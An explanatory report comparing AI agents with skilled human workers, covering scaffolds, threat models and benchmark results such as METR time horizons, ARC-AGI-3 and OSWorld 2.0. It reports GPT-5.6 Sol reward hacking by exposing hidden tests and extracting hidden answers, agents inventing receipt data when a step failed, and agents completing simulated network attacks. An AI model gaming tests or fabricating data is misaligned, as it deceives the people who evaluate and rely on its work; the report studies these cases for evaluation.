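# How far current AI agents resemble humans in capability and failure modes

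## What is being compared, and at what level

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a task without a person directing each one. Companies now give agents jobs that people do, such as writing software, answering customers and keeping accounts, and they tend to judge, manage and secure them using the concepts they already apply to staff. Whether those concepts fit depends on how closely an agent resembles a person. But "resembles" has several senses, and an agent may be like a person in one sense and quite unlike a person in another.

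### The parts of an agent

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions. This software is often called a scaffold.

Suppose the task is to close a firm's books for March. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that posts ledger entries. The model produces text that includes the name of a tool and how to use it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message that the job is finished.

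The model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write a call as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a, and the call does not change the function. The agent appears to remember because the scaffold resends the history with each call. That history has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at one call, which roughly corresponds to human working memory. Long-term knowledge is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent loses whatever no longer fits in the window unless the scaffold has saved it somewhere the model can look it up.

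Asking how humanlike "the model" is makes little sense without saying what surrounds it. Van Duijn and colleagues mention that language models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until a scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. People also rely on tools, as accountants do on spreadsheets, so the fair comparison is between a worker at a desk and the whole system.

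*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also addresses how much an agent's surroundings matter. It draws four dimensions from seven computer science definitions of an agent: autonomy (how far the system acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much the system can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity, and generality. It rates each from 0 to 5, and its account does not require humanlike beliefs or desires.

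| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements, and the two language models are old by now, but the ratings are useful for showing that agency isn't a single scale, because the car acts with more autonomy than the language models and is less general than either. Giving the same model different tools or a different environment can also change its profile a lot. Similarly, a person's autonomy at work depends partly on what their employer lets them sign.

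Training can make a model both more and less like a person. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, which could make it more humanlike because the text contains human concepts and habits. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work in which models that had never seen a colour arranged colour words internally in a way that corresponds to human colour perception. But the model also learns how likely different sequences of words are. GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher in 51% of cases when the answer was a likely sentence but in only 13% when it was an unlikely one, a much larger gap than one would expect from a person who understood the cipher. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts earn a reward that is used to adjust its weights. This is a little like learning a trade by practice,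 and one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came to reconsider its first approach to a problem without being programmed to. But when the reward depends only on a check of the final answer, the model doesn't have to reach that answer the way a person would. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes game-playing systems trained this way whose strategies human experts found close to nonsensical, although he adds that some had a complete view of the map and superhuman reaction times, which may partly explain why their play seemed so strange.

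### The worker, the agent and the superintelligence

This report compares a skilled human worker, a current AI agent, and a superintelligence. The human worker is employed, competent at the job in question, and equipped with the usual tools. The agent's capabilities are jagged, meaning very uneven when measured against the human's. The superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

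Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the first two. A speed superintelligence could do what a person does, only faster, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is especially good at tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves when members are added or better organised. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, gives Bostrom's definition of the third form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

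These forms of superintelligence differ in how unlike humans they would have to be. A pure speed superintelligence could have a person's thought patterns, errors and desires and still overwhelm everyone through speed alone. The members of a collective superintelligence might each be quite ordinary. Only a quality superintelligence has to be able to think of things that people cannot. Being unlike a human is therefore separate from being superintelligent, and an agent can be strange without being powerful. Present agents are already fast, and operators already run them in groups, so they have ingredients of the speed and collective forms, but they lack the superiority in nearly all cognitive work that the definition requires.

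### Four levels of resemblance

An agent may produce the same results as a worker, such as the same report, the same code or the same share of tasks completed. It may also work in the same way, taking similar steps in a similar order and relying on the same information. The two may go wrong on the same items and in the same way. Their motives can also be compared, meaning what each is trying to bring about, or whatever plays that part in an agent.

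An invented example shows how these levels can differ. A customer pays a firm $40,000 in March for work that the firm will do in April. The firm should record the payment as a liability, not revenue, until it has done the work. An accountant and an agent, each closing the March books, both enter it as revenue, so their ledgers are wrong by the same amount in the same line.

Suppose an accountant and an AI agent each book the same payment as revenue too early. The accountant knows the rule, but her bonus depends on the quarter's revenue, so she books the payment early and gives it a vague description. The agent matches the payment to an invoice for the same amount and posts it as it has posted two hundred others, without opening the folder that contains the contract with the April date. An auditor who sees only the ledgers could not tell the two cases apart. The result and the error on this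 item are the same, but the methods differ, and nothing on the agent's side corresponds to the bonus.

If the accountant is instead honest but hurried, she too matches the amounts and skips the contract, so she and the agent share a method, a result and an error on this payment. In April they may differ again, when she misses a contract because it is late on a Friday and the agent misses a different one because the file has an odd name. An agent whose training rewarded ledgers that met the revenue forecast might resemble the dishonest accountant in what its conduct tends towards, but differ in method and result. It might shift the dates of forty small invoices by a day each, a method she would never have used, and produce a different ledger.

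Evidence also gets harder to obtain as one moves from results to motives. Van Duijn and colleagues separate behavioural evidence (what a model does) from representational evidence (what information its internal activity encodes) and mechanistic evidence (whether that information drives the output). Results and errors are visible in behaviour. An agent's log shows part of its method, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, but a correct answer can come from sound reasoning, memorised test items or a shortcut that happened to work. To tell which, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. In the best-known case, they trained a small model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, read the state of the board from its internal activity, and changed one piece in that internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Van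 Duijn and colleagues find almost no evidence of this kind for agents at work, so claims about an agent's method deserve less confidence than claims about its results, and claims about its motives deserve even less.

### Differences by construction

Some differences between agents and people need no experiment, because they follow from how developers build and run the systems.

- A model is a file of numbers, and anyone who holds the file can copy it exactly. Two copies start with the same knowledge and the same weaknesses, although they may still answer the same prompt differently, since most systems choose each word partly at random.
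- An operator can run many copies at once, on separate tasks or on parts of a single one. How many is a question of hardware and cost.
- A new session begins from the same weights, with no memory of earlier sessions beyond what the scaffold has stored and puts back into the context window. An operator can also wind an agent back to an earlier point, and no trace of the discarded attempt remains in it.
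- Agents read and write far faster than people. Often the tools they have to wait for are the slowest part of the job.
- An agent has no salary, licence, reputation or liberty of its own to lose. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that its feedback comes without physical stakes, since it cannot die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense, at least not yet. Developers can penalise an output during training, and that alters the weights, but it is a way of changing the model and not a loss that a worker would recognise as one.

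### Why the threat model depends on the comparison

A threat model is a description of who or what might cause harm, and with what abilities and aims, that people use to design defences. They could treat an AI agent as a careless clerk, a dishonest insider (someone who uses legitimate access to cause harm), faulty software, or an early version of a superintelligent adversary.

Each candidate threat model contains a guess about how closely agents resemble people. What it says about abilities is a claim about results, and what it says about aims is a claim about motives. Its assumptions about method determine where a defender looks for signs of trouble, and its assumptions about errors determine what a reviewer checks twice. In the ledger case, an investigator who assumed dishonesty would look for a bonus and a cover-up. The investigator would find neither in the agent's case, and the misstatement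 would recur in April because the folder would still be unopened. An investigator who assumed an honest slip would miss the dishonest accountant's bonus and cover-up. Choosing between threat models therefore requires comparing agents with people fairly on all four levels.

### What makes a comparison fair

Firestone, a psychologist, takes his standard from research on infants and animals, which separates *competence* from *performance*. Competence is the internal knowledge that explains an ability, and performance is what a system does when tested on that ability. Babies stare measurably longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface, so they know about gravity even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. Poor motor control may hide that knowledge.

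The same can happen with machines. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition network call a cat a dog. Many researchers took this as proof of an alien kind of vision, but a network receives the exact digital file, while people see it through a screen and an eye. When researchers altered pictures to fool networks whose input first passed through a model of the human retina, the changes needed were visibly doglike, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog too. Firestone also describes putting a machine's limits on people. Networks had given patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they could only choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.

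Firestone argues that this reasoning cannot excuse every failure, because some differences remain after every accommodation, and those differences count for more as a result. Researchers raised a chimpanzee among people and taught it sign language, so that its vocal tract would not matter, but it still did not acquire the syntax. Image networks of the time had similar trouble judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

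The usual fault in comparing language models with people is unequal preparation. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which people beat language models at getting the verb right in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced. The paper adds that a model doesn't necessarily lack a competence because its method differs from ours. A system can add if it uses a general procedure, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it only looks up sums in a giant table.

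A fair test gives an agent and an accountant the same instructions, the same tools, enough time and a reason to try, but these conditions are hard to meet. An accountant who has spent five years at a firm has learned instructions that nobody wrote down, so giving both the same one-paragraph task description still leaves the agent with less information. Time is hard to equate because an agent and a person can do different amounts of work in an hour, and because the same model can fail with a small allowance of text for intermediate reasoning and succeed with a larger one. Firestone notes that experimenters who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, since a rat's response to money would reveal nothing about how it responds to reward. People in a test may need pay to take it seriously. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is probably a clear statement of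 what counts as success, though it is hard to be sure that the two are comparable.

The human results in a comparison need as much scrutiny as the machine's. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that critics examine the machine's score closely but hardly look at how the humans were selected and scored, and so measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, likewise argue that accurate claims about an algorithm depend on rigorous testing of people on the same task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, lists what to report about the human test: how many people took it, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the machine's.

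Equal conditions are right for measuring what an agent can do, but they differ from the conditions of the job. An employer deciding whether to hand over the March accounts needs to know how the agent performs with that office's folder structure and vague instructions, and competence that never appears there is of no use. Somebody drawing up a threat model needs to know more than how the agent ordinarily performs, because an agent that usually fails at a harmful task may still have the competence for it, which a better scaffold or longer reasoning could bring out.

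## Where agents surpass people and where they fall short

AI agents already outdo almost everyone at some very hard tasks, yet they leave most long office jobs unfinished or wrong. The clearest results come from four kinds of test: research-level mathematics, attacks on computer networks, unfamiliar puzzle games, and everyday work on a desktop computer. Some testers measured hundreds of people for comparison, while others relied on an estimate or had no human score.

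### Mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Tier 4 is the hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems, or 13%. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached about 88%. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, or all but one of the 43 problems now in Tier 4.

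Part of the climb from 38% to 88% comes from corrections to FrontierMath. An Epoch audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, noted that all models scored higher on the corrected set while their ranking stayed much the same.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should do better on those problems than on the 20 that Epoch held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the held-back ones, although with so few problems the difference could be chance. If Epoch still holds some problems back, Astra must have solved nearly all of them, because it missed only one problem in total.

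A Tier 4 score is the share of problems solved, and no panel of mathematicians has taken the same test for comparison. Each problem presumably has a few people who could solve it, including the person who wrote it. But modern mathematics is so specialised that these are different people for different problems, and probably no single mathematician could solve 42 of the 43 in any reasonable time. Astra's advantage over any one person is therefore partly its breadth.

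Claims from outside the benchmark are more striking but less certain. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A machine-checked proof would be strong evidence of ability, but this is a commentator's brief account and doesn't explain how Claude and Alpoge divided the work.

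### Network attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. A recent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

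Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so even the ranking of the two models is uncertain. Still, 32 steps is a long chain. If every step had to succeed on the first try, an agent would need about 98.4% reliability per step to finish the attack 60% of the time. Agents can retry, so the real figure may be lower. In March 2025, agents were bad at long chains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described them as struggling more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

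The human baseline for "The Last Ones" is an estimate that the attack would take a security professional roughly 20 hours. It doesn't include a success rate, so it can't show whether a professional would succeed in more than 6 of 10 attempts.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the games, tested people on them first. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), participants attended 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. On average they got through about nine games, though a few rushed and made little effort. *VISTA* (2026), a later paper on agents that play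 these games, adds that the 486 participants came from the general public, that ten people tried each game, and that the organisers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. At least two people have solved each game, but a typical participant may well have failed several. The efficiency baseline also makes human performance look better than is typical, because it is the median number of actions among people who completed a level and excludes those who gave up.

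A game's score combines completion with efficiency. According to *Schema* (2026), which evaluates an agent on the public games, the formula compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the human baseline, gives later levels more weight, and applies a quadratic penalty for extra actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

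ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-6 Astra got two different scores on the same set of games because it was run in two different harnesses. It scored 62.7% in the "Standard" harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. If it works out a rule and doesn't write it down, it has to work the rule out again. It scored 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the history when it grows long.

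The model is the same in both harnesses, so the gap comes mostly from memory. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

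ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because the participants in San Francisco had no notepad but remembered on every turn what they had worked out on the turn before.

By that measure, Astra is better than the typical successful participant. At maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the gap between people and AI in action efficiency to persist. People are still much cheaper. They cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game, or nearly $19,000 for the set of 55. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the result amounts to general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite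 goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Desktop work

Computer-use tests give an agent an ordinary desktop with windows, forms and files. In the first OSWorld benchmark, from 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents exceeded 85% on a revised version by July 2026. But those tasks were short, with a median time of about two minutes for a person.

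*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 longer tasks, with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the policy, operate an old web portal, match receipts to bank charges, find employee details in an earlier report, and notice an email that arrives mid-task and changes what it has to do.

The researchers check the final state of the computer against a list of conditions, about 27 per task on average, and report two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses part of the same benchmark, writes them out. If s_i is the fraction of credit that an agent earns on task i, then over N tasks:

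partial score = 100 × (s_1 + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted conditions on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the original tests, had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of tasks. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that Qwen-CUA-Max, a very large model built for computer use, had a partial score of 53.3% and fully completed 21.2% of tasks.

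Finance departments return expense claims with a wrong account code, so full completion is the relevant measure for an employer who wants to hand the job over to an agent. The partial score is more relevant if a person will check and finish the work. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, which isn't obviously cheaper than a clerk.

For the human baseline, two annotators completed each task and recorded how long it took, and the researchers dropped tasks that remained infeasible. The human success rate is therefore 100% by design, much as it is in ARC-AGI-3. Ordinary office workers would probably complete well under 100% of these tasks without a slip, since people failed more than a quarter of the much shorter, two-minute tasks in the first OSWorld. The agents' scores may also be out of date. OpenAI claims that Astra sets a new standard in computer use, and the best agents of late 2026 probably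 score above a fifth.

### METR's time horizon

These four tests have no common unit. METR's time horizon supplies one by expressing the difficulty of a task as the time it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works:

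1. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human runs, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results automatically. People review any run that looks like cheating.
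3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. Length goes on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as one equal step.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Let t be the length of a task, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve. The agent's chance of success is then:

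p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Halving t adds one to the logarithm, and b determines how much that raises p.

Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so if h is exactly 16 hours, b · log2(16/3.1) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386, which makes b about 0.59. The success rate would then be about 85% on a two-hour task, which is three halvings below 16 hours, and about 64% on an eight-hour task, which is one halving below.

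METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, so the 16-hour horizon is only a lower bound and this result is illustrative. Repeating the calculation with a 32-hour horizon and the same 80% point shows which parts of it are sensitive to the horizon.

| Length of task for a person | Success if h is 16 hours | Success if h is 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 92% |
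| 2 hours | 85% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 69% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 60% |

The uncertainty about h hardly affects the two-hour figure but matters a good deal for tasks that fill two working days.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to hand to an agent without review. At that horizon, an agent still fails one three-hour task in five, and few employers would keep a person who did the same. On the 16-hour curve, the success rate reaches 99% at a task length of about four minutes. That figure is a rough indication at best. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

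A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could hand those over with some confidence.

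METR's times are based on skilled people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and mostly attended leading universities. But they start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows it. The tasks also have clearer instructions and a more definite test of success than most paid work.

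The scale isn't quite even. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for an agent than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. However, when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

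Time horizons also depend on how much a model can reason before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when GPT-5.5 had to answer without writing out any reasoning, it reached a 50% success rate on questions that take people only about three minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem, because it cheated. In some tasks it smuggled code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Such behaviour is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the task-setter did not intend. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

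| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

None of the three is a good measure of what Sol can do. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust, and it relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

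### Jaggedness and the human yardstick

The word "jagged" for a profile this uneven comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants. The frontier is the boundary between what a model can and can't do, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can be on opposite sides of it. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's capabilities, consultants who used the model completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a task chosen to be beyond its capabilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants who worked without it.

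Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the whole range of abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of test results. They tested models on ten such abilities, weighted each at 10%, and set the level of a well-educated adult at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, which is unsurprising, since a model keeps nothing between sessions unless a scaffold saves it. Both models are now old, and another team might have weighted the abilities differently.

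One objection is that anything that isn't human will look jagged when measured against human abilities. Psychologists identified those ten abilities by studying how people differ from each other, and a list based on studying machines might look quite different. People would score very unevenly on a test built from that list, since they can follow a joke in a noisy room but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in a second. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from the effective altruism community, raises the related objection that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. If so, the gap between 98% on FrontierMath and 20.6% on desktop work has no clear meaning.

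Human abilities correlate. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why an employer can learn something from a short interview about tasks that never came up in it. Someone who can consolidate the accounts of six foreign subsidiaries can almost certainly copy a total from a receipt. Employers and security staff make this inference all the time, and they will apply it to agents unless they have a reason not to. One can test whether it holds for agents, without relying on an arbitrary choice of scale, by checking whether success on tasks that people find hard predicts success on tasks that people find easy.

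METR's 2025 study found that the time human experts needed for a software task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Human completion time is a weaker guide on desktop tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, which tested five models, 76.3% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours were hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. Only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for them. One booking task includes a pop-up window that drifts across the screen. A person easily closes it, but the agent acts on a screenshot a few seconds old and clicks where the button used to be. The researchers set their own cut-offs between easy and hard, and fewer than a third of the 108 tasks are in the short group, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

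Agents' abilities do correlate across model generations, in that a new model usually beats its predecessor on most tests. This helps a buyer choose between models, but not predict whether the chosen one can close a drifting pop-up. Agents also differ in their weak spots. In the same study, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), while Opus did better on tasks that require asking the user a question (52.0% against 43.1%).

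So the objection is right about the size of the gaps, and it's a good reason not to read much into a single total such as GPT-5's. But in practice, an agent's success at one job is still weaker evidence about the next job than a person's would be. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Many specific gaps between agents and people have closed quickly. On short desktop tasks, agents went from a sixth of the human score to above it in about two years. On ARC-AGI-3, they overtook people on the measure that the designers had expected to separate the two. Each time, testers have responded with harder tests. The newest benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to whether progress is slowing, because designers fill them with tasks that agents can't yet do, and some gap will be visible for as long as anyone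 can think of such tasks.

The sharpest divide in what agents do well at present seems to be between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

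A plausible reason for the divide is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to compute when a program either passes or fails its tests. A reward is much harder to compute for the choice of a research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's study of Anthropic concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and so might exaggerate the real improvement.

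OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the company's agents' unaided success rate on everyday research work at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may reflect task length.

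These rates are well below those implied by METR's curve. In the worked example above, Mythos Preview succeeds at about 80% of three-hour tasks, while OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours is 46%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this sort of discrepancy as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He also argues that it is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend extrapolated from METR's chart.

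Naam is probably right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. But some of the difference between METR's and OpenAI's results may come from how they estimate task length. METR's three hours is how long a task would take a capable person who is new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, who knows the code and the people, a three-hour task involves more work, and an equally able agent would score lower. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, so agents are catching up on messy work too, though they started further behind.

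## How agents and people do the same work

An agent and a person can produce equally good spreadsheets in quite different ways, and a success rate doesn't show how either did it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 office tasks and compared the recordings step by step. The agents took much the same overall steps as the people but carried them out almost entirely by writing programs. When a step failed, they sometimes made up the data.

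### Recording the work

To find tasks that represent a lot of office work, the researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They kept 287 occupations that involve computer work and picked out five shared skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimated that these skills affect 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. The 16 tasks included checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a company's landing page.

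The researchers hired three freelancers for each task through Upwork, an online marketplace, and let them use any software, including AI. Four agents also did every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. All four are well behind the best agents of late 2026.

A person's recording contained 5,831 clicks, keystrokes and other actions on average, and still 981 after the researchers had merged runs of typing and scrolling. An agent's had about 34. To make the two comparable, the researchers turned each recording into a workflow, a short list of steps that each have a goal:

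1. A program compares each screenshot with the next and marks a boundary wherever the picture changes a lot, for example when someone leaves the browser for a spreadsheet.
2. These cuts are too fine, because zooming in on a page also changes the picture. A language model therefore joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose. Widening a column, putting the header in bold and adding borders become one step, "apply formatting".
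3. The model writes down the goal of each piece and summarises groups of pieces into larger steps, until it reaches the whole task.
4. A model matches the steps of a person's workflow with those of an agent's, and the researchers correct the matches by hand.

People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, close to the 84.0% alignment between people who worked without AI. Of the matched steps, 99.8% came in the same order.

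The 83% figure probably overstates how humanlike the agents were. The goals come from a language model's description of the recording, and for agents that description often just repeated the user's instruction. In one case, the model described an agent as extracting data from five receipts when it was inventing five entries. That step would count as matching that of a person who had read the receipts.

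### Programs in place of windows and menus

Agents and people look much less alike at the next level of detail. Agents' finer steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also wrote programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who worked through windows and menus. Agents could click and type too, but their rate of program use was 93.8%, and it was high even for design. A person making slides opens PowerPoint and arranges the content by hand, while an agent writes code that generates the file and may never look at a slide. For the landing page, OpenHands with GPT-4o drew a picture with a basic graphics library, the same scaffold with Claude wrote a web page in HTML, and ChatGPT Agent called an image generator.

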